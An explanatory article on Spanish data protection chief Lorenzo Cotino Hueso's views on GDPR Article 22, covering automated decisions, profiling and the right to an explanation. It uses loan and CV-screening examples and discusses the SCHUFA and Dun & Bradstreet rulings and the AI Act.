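# Lorenzo Cotino Hueso on data protection law, automated decisions and AI

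## Who is Lorenzo Cotino, and what does Article 22 of the GDPR say?

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso is a Spanish constitutional lawyer who works on data protection, artificial intelligence and fundamental rights. He is a professor at the University of Valencia and, since February 2025, president of the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD). In Spain, the agency enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of information about identifiable people. Much of his academic writing concerns decisions, such as refusing a loan, that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR limits those decisions, and lawyers still disagree about how far the limits go.

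### Career

Cotino wrote his doctoral thesis on the constitutional position of the armed forces and moved into technology law in the early 2000s. From 2000 to 2019 he also sat as a deputy judge in administrative cases at the High Court of the Valencian Community, with more than 900 judgments by his own count. He became a full professor in 2017. According to his *Curriculum Vitae académico de Lorenzo Cotino Hueso*, he led a publicly funded project of eleven researchers on rights and safeguards against automated decisions between 2020 and 2022.

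In the same years he supervised Adrián Palma Ortigosa's doctoral thesis, *Régimen jurídico de la toma de decisiones automatizadas* (2021). The thesis examines, in more than 500 pages, how data protection law applies to automated decisions, from the design of a system to the rights of the people it affects. Palma Ortigosa then published a book, *Decisiones automatizadas y protección de datos* (2022), for which Cotino wrote the introductory study.

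His appointment as president involved a selection committee, the Government and Parliament. The Justice Committee of the Congress of Deputies ratified him by an absolute majority on 19 February 2025, according to the AEPD's *Lorenzo Cotino Hueso and Francisco Pérez Bes, appointed president and deputy* (2025). The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 142/2025, de 25 de febrero* (2025) formally appointed him six days later. The term is five years, renewable for another five. His academic writings predate this process and do not commit the agency he now runs.

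### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

The GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018. In the regulation, the "data subject" is the person whom personal information is about, and the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use that information.

For example, someone applies for a loan on a bank's website. Software collects the applicant's income, debts and repayment history and estimates the chance of default. It then compares the estimate with a cut-off and refuses the loan within seconds, without anyone at the bank looking at the file.

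Article 22(1) gives the applicant the right not to be subject to a "decision based solely on automated processing ...", if that decision has legal effects or affects the applicant in a similarly significant way. The loan refusal fits this description, and Recital 71, part of the explanatory text before the articles, uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Cases are harder when a person takes some part in the decision, or when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with the second situation in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023.

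The wording leaves open whether this is a right or a prohibition. The word "right" suggests that the applicant has to invoke it, so the bank could automate its refusals until someone objected. If the paragraph is a prohibition, the bank may not automate the refusal unless an exception covers it, even if the applicant does nothing. The difference is large in practice because people rarely object to a process they do not know about. The second reading prevails among European institutions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that automated processing is lawful "only" under one of the exceptions. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, also describes the provision as a prohibition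 with limited exemptions.

Paragraph 2 contains the exceptions. There are three:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and itself lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Our bank would probably rely on the contract exception, which requires the automated refusal to be "necessary". Read strictly, that word would rule out the refusal, because the bank could pay staff to read applications, but this reading would leave very little of the exception. The bank could instead ask for consent, perhaps with a box on the application form.

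Cotino Hueso (2017), in *Big data e inteligencia artificial*, called consent the backbone of data protection law and argued that it had broken long ago. People mostly consent by default, and with big data and AI they cannot know what they are agreeing to, because the purposes and algorithms are often unknown when the controller collects the data. Consent then becomes symbolic and leaves the controller free to use the data as it likes. He wanted the law to rely instead on duties that bind the controller in advance, such as building privacy into a system's design and assessing its impact before use. He was writing about consent in general, not Article 22, but his criticism applies there too, since a loan applicant who needs the money and cannot see the scoring model is badly placed to give meaningful consent.

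Paragraph 3 sets the minimum safeguards where the controller relies on contract or consent. The applicant can have a person at the bank intervene, present his or her side of the case, and contest the refusal. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions authorised by a law, because that law must provide the safeguards itself. It also does not require the controller to explain the decision, and scholars have debated this omission ever since.

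Cotino considered human intervention important from the start. In the 2017 article he welcomed the use of big data and AI in public administration, policing and the courts. He thought an automated decision could be very positive if people reviewed or completed it using their intuition and expert knowledge. This is more demanding than Article 22(3), which provides for human intervention only when the person affected asks for it.

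Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, which the GDPR calls "special categories": health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few others. Even where an exception applies, the bank may not base its decision on such data unless the applicant has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must also be in place. Cotino Hueso pointed out that software can bypass this protection by using apparently harmless facts, such as smoking habits, to build profiles that correlate with race or another protected trait. The Court of Justice has since narrowed this gap, holding in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait can also count as sensitive.

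All four paragraphs still stand as the EU adopted them in 2016, but they may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would redraft Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The governments resisted, and in March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a first Council draft that appeared to drop this restructuring (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council of the EU working paper from April kept the existing structure but addressed the problem of necessity. Under its version of the accompanying recital, a bank relying on the contract exception would not have to show that only a machine could take the decision, which would resolve our bank's difficulty in its favour. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of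 the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Parliament still had no position four days later, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

### Profiling is not the same as deciding

Article 22 mentions profiling in passing. Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines it as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict matters such as work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, reliability or movements. This definition does not require a decision, though readers often confuse profiling with the automated decisions that Article 22 covers.

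The bank can therefore profile its customers without deciding anything, for example by scoring them all for their likely interest in a mortgage and leaving the scores in a database. Article 22 does not apply in that case. The bank can also make an automated decision without profiling, as when its software rejects every application that lacks a copy of an identity document. Nothing about the applicant has been evaluated or predicted, but the refusal may hurt just as much. The loan example involves both, since the estimate of default is the profile and the refusal is the decision.

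There is also a mixed case, probably the most common, in which the software produces the score and a loan officer makes the decision with the score on the screen. Formally, this is profiling followed by a human decision, but whether it falls outside Article 22 depends on what the officer actually does.

Palma Ortigosa likewise separates fully automated decisions with significant effects from partly automated ones and from fully automated ones that have little effect, and he discusses profiling under its own heading. Similarly, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives businesses one set of checks for profiling and automated decisions in general and a further set for decisions under Article 22. Even when profiling falls outside Article 22, the controller needs a legal basis for it and must respect the rest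 of the GDPR, including the right of access and, in many cases, the right to object.

### What the controller has to tell people

Three provisions require controllers to give information about automated decisions, in almost identical words. They differ in when they apply.

| Provision | When it applies | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects data from the person, and informs them at that moment | The notice on the application form |
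| Article 14(2)(g) | The controller gets data from somewhere else, and informs the person within a month at most | Repayment history from a credit agency |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks for access to their data | A letter to the bank after the refusal |

Under each of them, the controller must disclose the existence of automated decision-making covered by Article 22, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe its significance and likely consequences for the person. The duty applies "at least" to Article 22 decisions, so controllers may owe the same information in other cases.

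Timing explains much of the later argument. A notice under Article 13 reaches the applicant before the software has decided anything, so it can only describe how the system works in general. The applicant can make a request under Article 15 after the decision, to find out why the bank refused this particular loan. Both articles use the same words, which leaves open whether they mean the same thing in each.

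Recital 71 lists safeguards similar to those in Article 22(3), but adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The GDPR doesn't mention an explanation of a decision anywhere else. A recital helps courts interpret the articles but does not create a duty by itself, and this mismatch led to the dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation at all.

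Cotino Hueso wrote about the issue as "algorithmic transparency" a year before the GDPR applied. He complained that access to algorithms had become almost a privilege, and that public bodies had become customers of private suppliers and could not always inspect the systems they used. American scholars had tried to derive a duty of openness from due process, the guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. Cotino doubted that the corresponding guarantee in Article 24 of the Spanish Constitution went that far, and he looked to the right of access in data protection law instead. He endorsed another author's proposal for an "amplified" right of access, which would let people find out which operations a controller had run on their data, what new information it had calculated and how it had used the results.

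This would go further than Article 15(1)(h) by covering calculated information whether or not a decision followed. But it would do less to explain a decision, because a loan applicant could not tell from a list of operations and results which of them was decisive.

### The AI Act and the two Spanish agencies

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is built around AI systems rather than personal data. It bans a few practices and places its heaviest remaining duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight, so that people can question and override the output. These duties apply even if a loan officer makes the final decision, so they cover cases that Article 22 may not. Article 86 of the Act also deals with explaining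 certain decisions to the people they affect. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council agreed a timetable for the high-risk rules in May 2026.

Spain has separate bodies for data protection and AI. The AEPD is an independent authority that can investigate and fine companies under the GDPR. The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), which the Government set up in 2023, answers to a ministry. A bank's scoring software could interest both bodies, and how they should divide the work is disputed. Cotino has firm views on this, and in 2017 he had already described data protection authorities as well suited to supervise companies that trade in personal data.

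### Cotino's writings since 2017

Cotino Hueso lists more than 170 articles and chapters up to 2022, on subjects from education to pandemic curfews. These are the main ones on algorithms and automated decisions, plus one article published after 2022.

- **2017:** *Big data e inteligencia artificial*, in the applied ethics journal *Dilemata*. Besides consent and transparency, it argues that a harm too slight for one person to notice may still be serious for a whole group, so that fundamental rights need a collective dimension.
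- **2019:** A long article on the risks of AI and the models open to the law, in a special issue of an administrative law review that he coordinated with Andrés Boix.
- **2020:** A commentary on SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, after a court in The Hague ruled against it.
- **2021:** A critique of the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, with five co-authors, and a guide to data protection in AI research.
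- **2022:** Two edited volumes, one on rights and safeguards against AI and automated decisions, the other on transparency and explainability. His chapter in the second asks what transparency is for, who should receive it and how much they need. In the same year he published an article on facial recognition whose title prefers regulating well to banning badly.
- **2023:** An article in the *Revista Canaria* in which Cotino Hueso works with factors such as the "high risk" label, mass use and how far a system individualises its decisions.

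## When does Cotino think a decision counts as automated?

Cotino thinks a decision can count as automated even if a person signs it, as long as software has in substance determined the outcome. He has argued this as a scholar and as president of the AEPD. But he accepts openly automated decisions in situations where some administrative lawyers reject them.

### The problem with "solely"

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a controller who takes that word literally can easily avoid the article. Suppose our bank pays an employee to click "confirm" on every refusal the software proposes, three hundred times a day. The bank can then say that no refusal is solely automated, because a person takes part in each one. Applicants lose the safeguards of Article 22, although the software assesses them exactly as before.

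An authority can try to escape both European and Spanish rules on automated decisions by putting an official somewhere in the procedure. Europe's data protection authorities addressed the crudest version of this in 2018 guidelines, under which human involvement counts only if it is meaningful rather than token and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. Cotino Hueso cited this test in his 2023 *Revista Canaria* article, *Los usos de la inteligencia artificial en el sector público*, but still saw a "dangerous flight from the law". Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015, on the public sector, leaves a similar gap because its few safeguards cover only acts that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, without a public employee directly involved.

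In November 2025, by then president of the AEPD, he made the point again with an example from recruitment. Cotino Hueso (2025), in *Protección de datos en IA. Nuevos problemas a resolver*, described software that picks five CVs out of sixty, after which a person chooses among the five. Formally a person has decided, but in his view the system has strongly influenced the decision. The published transcript of this speech was revised by AI, so his exact words may have differed.

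The company rejects fifty-five of the applicants before anyone there has read their CVs. If each rejection is a separate decision, those fifty-five decisions are solely automated even on the literal reading. The other five applicants get a human decision, provided that the recruiter actually reads what they sent. The difficulty arises only if we treat the whole recruitment as a single decision, because then a person takes the last step and the employer can point to that person. Cotino treated it as a single decision and looked at its substance. Counting sixty decisions is simpler and gives the same result for the people who most need protection.

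The case is harder if the software ranks all sixty applicants and the recruiter may open any file. Nobody is excluded in advance, but the result is the same if the recruiter never looks past the fifth name. Whether Article 22 applies would then depend on the recruiter's behaviour, such as how often he or she has picked someone ranked below fifth.

If Article 22 does apply, the employer, like the bank, would probably have to rely on the contract exception, because job applicants are rarely free to refuse consent.

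### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice addressed a similar problem on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against the company. The applicant sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

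The Court held that the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and the calculation was profiling in which no person took part. For the effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The Court's main reason was that treating the score as only preparation would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not owe the applicant information about the logic of an automated decision, because it would not have made one. The lender would owe that information but would not have it. The Court also described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle.

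Cotino Hueso told his audience in 2025 that recent judgments had extended protection to decisions substantially based on automated processing. He did not name them, but SCHUFA is the obvious one. His summary slightly overstates that ruling. The Court kept the word "solely" and treated an earlier, fully automated step, the score, as the decision. The difference between the two readings may not matter to an employer that runs its own screening tool, but where two companies are involved, it affects which of them has to answer to the applicant.

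That is also where the ruling is most open to criticism. The safeguards in Article 22(3) are of little use against SCHUFA, because only the lender can grant a loan, and the lender may now argue that someone else made the automated decision. The condition also means that a score could be a decision when one bank follows it and mere information when another weighs it against other evidence, although SCHUFA calculates it in the same way for both and may not know what either does with it. It is also unclear how strongly a lender must rely on the score. The Court did not need to settle this, because it had a finding that poor scores almost always led to refusal.

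### Six levels of automation

Most of Cotino's academic work on this question concerns public authorities, where the line between human and automated decisions is often blurred. In his 2023 article, he used a scale of automation by the researcher Roehl, which he took from a summary by another scholar, Moral. The scale resembles the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
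|---|---|---|
| A. Minimal automation | Helps with writing; the official decides everything | A word processor and a paper checklist |
| B. Data retrieval | Collects and presents the relevant data | Finding a student's income in government databases for a grant application |
| C. Procedural steps | Also suggests what to do next | A US system for disability aid to children, which sends complex cases to an official |
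| D. Assisted decision | Proposes a few outcomes, or a single one | The same US system, where it recommends an outcome in simple cases |
| E. Automated decision | Decides, without an official | Setting the amount of a student grant |
| F. Autonomous decision | Decides, using unsupervised machine learning that keeps changing | None given |

Levels E and F fall within Article 22 if the effects are serious enough. The loan officer with a score on the screen is at Level D, where a token signature does the most damage. Cotino found the scale useful but not decisive, because an authority can insert a fully automated output into a longer procedure that involves people, as with the five-out-of-sixty shortlist. He also warned against being less careful at the lower levels, because poor data or a mistake in a simple formula can spoil a decision that is formally made by a human.

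Cotino feared that the AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems, though meant to protect people, could remove their safeguards. An authority could comply by having staff monitor the system, then argue that its decisions are no longer solely automated. Article 22 would then no longer apply, and people would lose the explanation they are owed for a solely automated decision.

Cotino Hueso rejected this outcome. He argued that overseeing a system is not involvement in its decisions, because staff can check that the system works properly in general while every individual decision remains completely automated. He added that public authorities would owe people good administration and due process in any case. The first argument also applies to our bank, but the second applies only to public bodies.

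Cotino was writing about the draft of December 2022, a year and a half before the EU adopted the Act. The final text keeps the oversight requirement, so the risk he described remains. Article 86 partly addresses his concern, because it also covers decisions that are not fully automated.

### Choosing whom to inspect

Tax offices and labour inspectorates use software to choose which people or companies to look into. An inspector then investigates, and an official signs any penalty. Cotino Hueso quotes Alejandro Huergo, a Spanish administrative lawyer, who concluded that the selection stage has an almost total "legal irrelevance". On this view, the law should focus on the inspection and the penalty, where people do the work and the citizen can respond.

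Cotino admitted that Spanish legislation and case law seemed to support Huergo. He still objected, because these systems determine or guide what officials do next. When the systems make errors, officials investigate innocent people or overlook offenders. He ranked selecting targets for inspection and law enforcement as the public use of AI with the greatest impact, above awarding contracts and grants.

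Cotino's main evidence was SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. SyRI combined data from several public bodies and flagged people who might deserve investigation, but it didn't impose penalties or stop payments. But in February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, largely because outsiders couldn't verify how the system reached its results.

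The case is good evidence against the claim that selection is legally irrelevant. It is weaker support for the claim that selection is an automated decision under Article 22, because the Dutch court left that question open and relied on the Convention. SCHUFA later filled part of this gap, since it suggests that the software's list could itself be the decision if inspectors follow it in almost every case. One would still have to show that being selected affects a person about as seriously as a legal decision does. That seems plausible for a benefit claimant who faces a home visit, but less so for a taxpayer who only has to send in receipts.

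### May a machine decide alone?

Cotino Hueso reports that Diana-Urania Galetta, an Italian administrative lawyer, has the opposite concern. She thinks no authority should automate a decision that binds a citizen, even where the law leaves the official no choice. In her view, software may manage the documents and data a person uses to decide, and the official in charge must always supervise the result. She relied on 2018 rulings in which the administrative court for Lazio held that a system cannot replace an official's own inquiry and judgment.

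Cotino did not accept a ban on automated decisions where the law leaves little discretion. If a statute fixes a student grant by income and family size, an official who repeats the calculation adds little. He saw more danger in automating decisions that require technical discretion, and still more in automating those that involve political choices or vague legal concepts. He also thought Galetta was too relaxed about preparatory work, since software that only prepares a file may determine who is inspected or penalised.

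Cotino thought it "more than questionable" to have an official check every decision when the person affected has not asked for it. He considered such checks unnecessary if the system had enough legal and technical backing, and thought people should supervise how the system works in general. This differs from the human review he had wanted in 2017.

Cotino has the better argument on tightly regulated decisions, and the exception in Article 22 for decisions authorised by law supports him. But much depends on what counts as "enough backing". An official who checks each file may notice an error that the affected person would miss, particularly if that person doesn't know how to calculate the grant. Cotino himself argued in the same article that the law should tolerate less error in systems that authorities apply to thousands of people, because one fault repeats in every case.

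### What the human has to do

In his 2025 speech, Cotino Hueso called for stronger transparency, explainability and human oversight where software largely determines the decision. He said the person overseeing it needs training and enough knowledge to question the result when necessary, and that approving the recommendation automatically is not enough.

He then qualified this by saying that some systems are too complex for any one person to understand fully, so it may take other systems to audit them. He gave the example of deepfakes, which people can hardly detect without technical help. He put it more strongly at a meeting of privacy professionals in Madrid in May 2026, saying that human supervision "will inevitably have to be automated in many of its tasks", according to *The AEPD requests "clear" regulations on the use of personal data* (2026), a report by ECIJA, the law firm that hosted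 the event. apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026) noted the tension with his call at the same meeting for more human control.

The tension is smaller than it looks if we separate supervising a system from deciding about a particular person. Supervision includes spotting errors, checking whether results differ between groups, and noticing when performance drops. A bank that scores a million applications cannot do this by hand, but software can do much of it. Cotino's argument about the AI Act implies that supervising a system, whether people or machines do it, should never count as human involvement in the individual decision. An authority can then automate decisions under clear rules, admit that it does so, and provide the safeguards of Article 22. If it claims instead that a person decides, that person must really decide. Cotino has not set out this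 scheme in one place, but most of what he has said fits it.

Cotino Hueso also made a remark in 2025 that does not fit with his others. He said that a well-designed, robust, audited and transparent system may be more objective than some human decisions. He could therefore imagine requiring officials to give reasons for departing from its recommendation, as they do when they contradict a technical report.

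The first half applies only under demanding conditions, and real products can fall well short of them. *Humanless Resources?*, published by Privacy International in July 2026, reports tests of two AI recruitment platforms. The same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. These results do not refute Cotino, who was speaking of systems that pass an audit, but an employer who buys a recruitment tool can't assume that it would pass.

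The proposed duty to give reasons is the weaker half of the proposal. A technical report normally contains reasons that an official can answer, but a score of 43 out of 100 doesn't. If officials must give reasons only when they disagree with the recommendation, an official with two hundred files will tend to agree. The rule would encourage the automatic approval that Cotino says is not enough, and could bring the decision back within Article 22. Requiring reasons for agreeing too would remove much of the problem, though it would take more time.

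### The AEPD's warning on CV screening

In September 2026, the AEPD took up a case close to his example. A company planned to use an AI tool to analyse CVs, score candidates and possibly rank them, for recruitment and internal moves. It had told its staff about the tool but had not yet started using it. The agency sent the company a formal warning, which the GDPR allows authorities to issue when planned processing might break the rules. A warning is not a fine or a finding that the company has broken the law.

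According to the AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026), the company must assess the risks in advance and tell candidates clearly what part the tool plays in their evaluation. The company had said that a person would make the final decision. The agency replied, according to El Derecho's *La AEPD recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en análisis de CV* (2026), that this person must be able to assess the score critically and decide independently. Whether Article 22 applies would depend on how the tool actually works and how much people take part.

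The AEPD's standard for the human decision-maker is close to the one Cotino, its president, described ten months earlier, but the agency was more cautious about Article 22. Cotino presented his shortlist as a case where people need extra protection, whereas the AEPD left the classification open, which is reasonable for a tool nobody had used yet. If the company's recruiters read only the candidates at the top of the ranking, the question of whether Article 22 covers the other fifty-five will come up again.

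Some duties, such as the risk assessment and the information for candidates, apply whether or not a decision counts as automated. Cotino has stressed that compliance must cover the whole GDPR, not only Article 22, according to ECIJA's *The AEPD defines its roadmap in the face of the new risks*.

### The proposed rewording

The Digital Omnibus would not settle any of this, because the Commission's draft keeps the word "solely". It would still be unclear whether a recruiter's click is enough to stop a decision from counting as solely automated.

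The rewording is uncertain in any case. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the governments and Parliament cannot start until Parliament has settled its position.

Cotino's comments on the reform have been about other provisions. In November 2025, the day before the Commission published its proposal, he spoke about the definition of personal data and the rules on sensitive data. In May 2026, in Madrid, he discussed AI training and biometrics. He did not take a position on Article 22 on either occasion.

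## What explanation does Cotino think people are owed?

Cotino thinks that how much explanation people should get, and how technical it should be, depends on what they need it for. Someone who wants to contest a loan refusal needs the reasons for it, while an inspector needs documents that would mean little to the applicant. Cotino set this out in 2022, when lawyers still disagreed about whether the GDPR entitled the applicant to any reasons. The Court of Justice decided in February 2025 that it does.

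### Reasons for the decision, or a description of the system?

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. This could mean a general description of the system or the reasons for a particular decision. If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, for example, the bank could tell her that it looks at income, debts and repayment history, and that a low score leads to refusal. It could send that explanation to every customer. Or it could explain her own refusal by telling her that two missed payments pushed her score below the cut-off.

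In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and the press took up the phrase. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). Only recital 71, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of a decision, and they thought legislators had deliberately kept it out of Article 22. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation of the decision. The governments suggested putting it in a recital instead, and the final text did.

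Wachter and colleagues thought that notices under Articles 13 and 14 could not explain a decision either, because they come before it. Even when people ask afterwards under Article 15, in their view, the controller has to describe only how the system works in general. They called this a "right to be informed". They accepted that courts might one day interpret the safeguards of Article 22 as requiring more.

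Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), thought the debate had concentrated on the wrong article. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 are binding, and that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, who is probably not a programmer. As a practical test, they proposed that the information must at least let people exercise their rights, for example by showing whether they have a claim for discrimination. They also disputed the distinction between explaining the system and explaining a decision. A machine learning model generally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who fully understood the model and knew an applicant's data could work out why it refused her.

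That last argument is weaker than it seems, because neither side thought the GDPR required a complete explanation of the model, and an accurate summary can still leave the applicant guessing. Their practical test is stronger, because such a summary does not help her contest the decision. The best evidence on the other side is the drafting history, but it shows only that legislators kept the right out of Article 22. It is little help in working out what they meant by "meaningful information" in Article 15.

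### Transparency for what, and for whom?

In *Transparencia y explicabilidad de la inteligencia artificial y “compañía”* (2022), Cotino took it as given that data protection law imposes "intense" duties to inform and explain, and concentrated on what those duties are for. He argued that transparency is a metaphor and a tool, so its content changes with its purpose. People may want it to contest a decision, to find discrimination, or to check the programmers who turn a statute into code. He added that some people who call for transparency forget that its purpose is often prosaic, as when a company needs to know how to use software it has bought.

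Cotino drew on Dutch government guidelines for how much explanation to give. They call for more transparency when a decision has a greater effect on the citizen, is more automated, or relies on a more complex and opaque algorithm. Transparency has limits, since too much information can confuse people or endanger privacy, security and intellectual property.

In 2022 Cotino accepted that more human participation and supervision could justify less explanation. Under that rule, a bank could appoint a supervisor and tell applicants less. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 warning about authorities that use human oversight to avoid Article 22. His scale for how much explanation is owed works only if human control means people who really take part in the individual decision.

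Cotino Hueso also divided transparency by audience. Internal transparency is for the organisations that buy, distribute or use a system, and for the auditors and authorities that check it. It is detailed and often confidential. External transparency is for the public and the people whom the system affects. The draft AI Act of the time dealt mostly with internal transparency. For example, it required suppliers to keep technical documentation for the authorities for ten years. For external transparency, it required notices about chatbots and deepfakes, and a public database of some high-risk systems.

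He pointed out a common misunderstanding here. The draft promised information to the "user", which sounds like the loan applicant but meant the bank.

Cotino thinks external information does not have to be simple. People may need technical detail to exercise their rights, and researchers and campaign groups may need it too. He recommended providing the information in layers, with a short general account first and more detail for those who want it.

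### Interpretable, explainable, auditable, traceable

Technical and legal writers use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently, and Cotino Hueso concluded that the three were practically inseparable. The loan example still shows some useful differences between them.

Cotino followed María Estrella Gutiérrez David, a Spanish constitutional lawyer, in treating interpretability as a passive quality of a model and explainability as an active one. If a bank scores loan applicants with a short table that adds points for income and deducts some for each missed payment, the model is interpretable because a loan officer can redo the sum by hand. A neural network is not interpretable in this way, because it makes far too many calculations for a person to follow. The bank may still be able to explain a refusal by using another technique to estimate which data affected the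 score most, but the explanation has to suit its audience.

Auditability means someone can examine the algorithm, the data and the design process. An auditor could run thousands of old applications through the software and check whether it refuses women more often than men with the same finances, which an applicant cannot discover from her own file.

Traceability depends on records. If the bank has logged which software version it used and which data went in, it can later find that the score included a debt she had already paid. Without the log, the bank may be unable to explain its refusal, and the auditor has little to examine.

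### What the AEPD suggested telling people

In slides from October 2024, when he was still a professor, Cotino Hueso (2024) reproduced an AEPD list of information that could matter to a person facing an automated decision. The agency offered the list as an example, so it is not a legal minimum. The list mixes items for different readers, as the loan case shows.

| Information | Whom it mainly helps | Use in the loan example |
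|---|---|---|
| The actual data used, and how old they are | The applicant | She can spot a debt she has paid |
| The relative weight of each item | The applicant | She learns which facts are worth disputing |
| The quality of the training data and the type of patterns used | An auditor | It may reveal that the bank trained the software on unsuitable customers |
| The profiles made and their implications | The applicant | She learns that the bank has classed her as high-risk |
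| Accuracy or error rates | An auditor | They show whether the software is good enough to use |
| Whether there is qualified human supervision | Both | She learns whether someone competent oversees the software |
| Audits and certifications, including the latest audit if the system keeps changing | An auditor or authority | She has to take the results on trust |
| If the system contains data about identifiable third parties, a warning against using them without a legal basis | Whoever receives such data | It does not help her contest the refusal |

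The applicant can't tell from an error rate of 8% whether she is one of the errors. The weights are more useful, but they can mislead her if the bank gives only averages. Repayment history may matter most across all customers, while her short employment record decided her case. She would probably first ask what would have had to be different for the bank to say yes, and the list leaves that out too.

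### The refused phone contract

An Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK, because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had calculated automatically that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the calculation. The company argued that it could withhold this as a trade secret, but lost in court in 2019.

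The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal. After losing in court, the company gave her no further information, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. CK sued again, and the Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what explanation the company owed her.

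On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the provision, since people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, and cited recital 71 in support.

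An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the company to hand over, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value it gave CK for each factor. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company cannot use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. It must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, including why the real assessment differed from the score it gave CK. The Court stressed in its judgment that people must understand which of their data the company used. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the company used them.

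The Court suggested that one way to do this is to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. Our bank could write, "If you had owed €3,000 less, we would have approved your loan."

A company can no longer refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. If it thinks the explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot decide the outcome in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The same applies to data about other people. In Spain, the AEPD may have to weigh the interests, and its new president had taken up his appointment only days before the judgment. The judgment sets no deadline or procedure for this, so a company could delay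 by sending the agency a large file.

The ruling settles the main dispute against Wachter and colleagues, because it lets people ask for the reasons for a particular decision after it is made, at least where Article 22(1) covers it. The Court did not discuss the drafting history. It relied on Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had proposed, and its test is close to theirs.

It also fits Cotino's approach well, since both start from what the person needs the information for. They match less closely on technical detail, because the Court wanted a concise explanation for the person affected, while Cotino thought some people would need much more. His layers would satisfy both, provided that the bank puts the short answer first.

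The ruling still leaves CK without a general way to check the company's account of what it did with her personal data. The Viennese court had asked whether she must be able to check that the explanation was true, but the Court of Justice said only that she could use the right of access to check the data themselves.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right depends on an automated decision, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final choice. It therefore covers a loan refusal by an officer who read the system's score and thought about it first.

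The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so our applicant asks the bank and not the software company. It covers the systems in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure, and so includes tools for recruitment, access to public benefits and credit scoring. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

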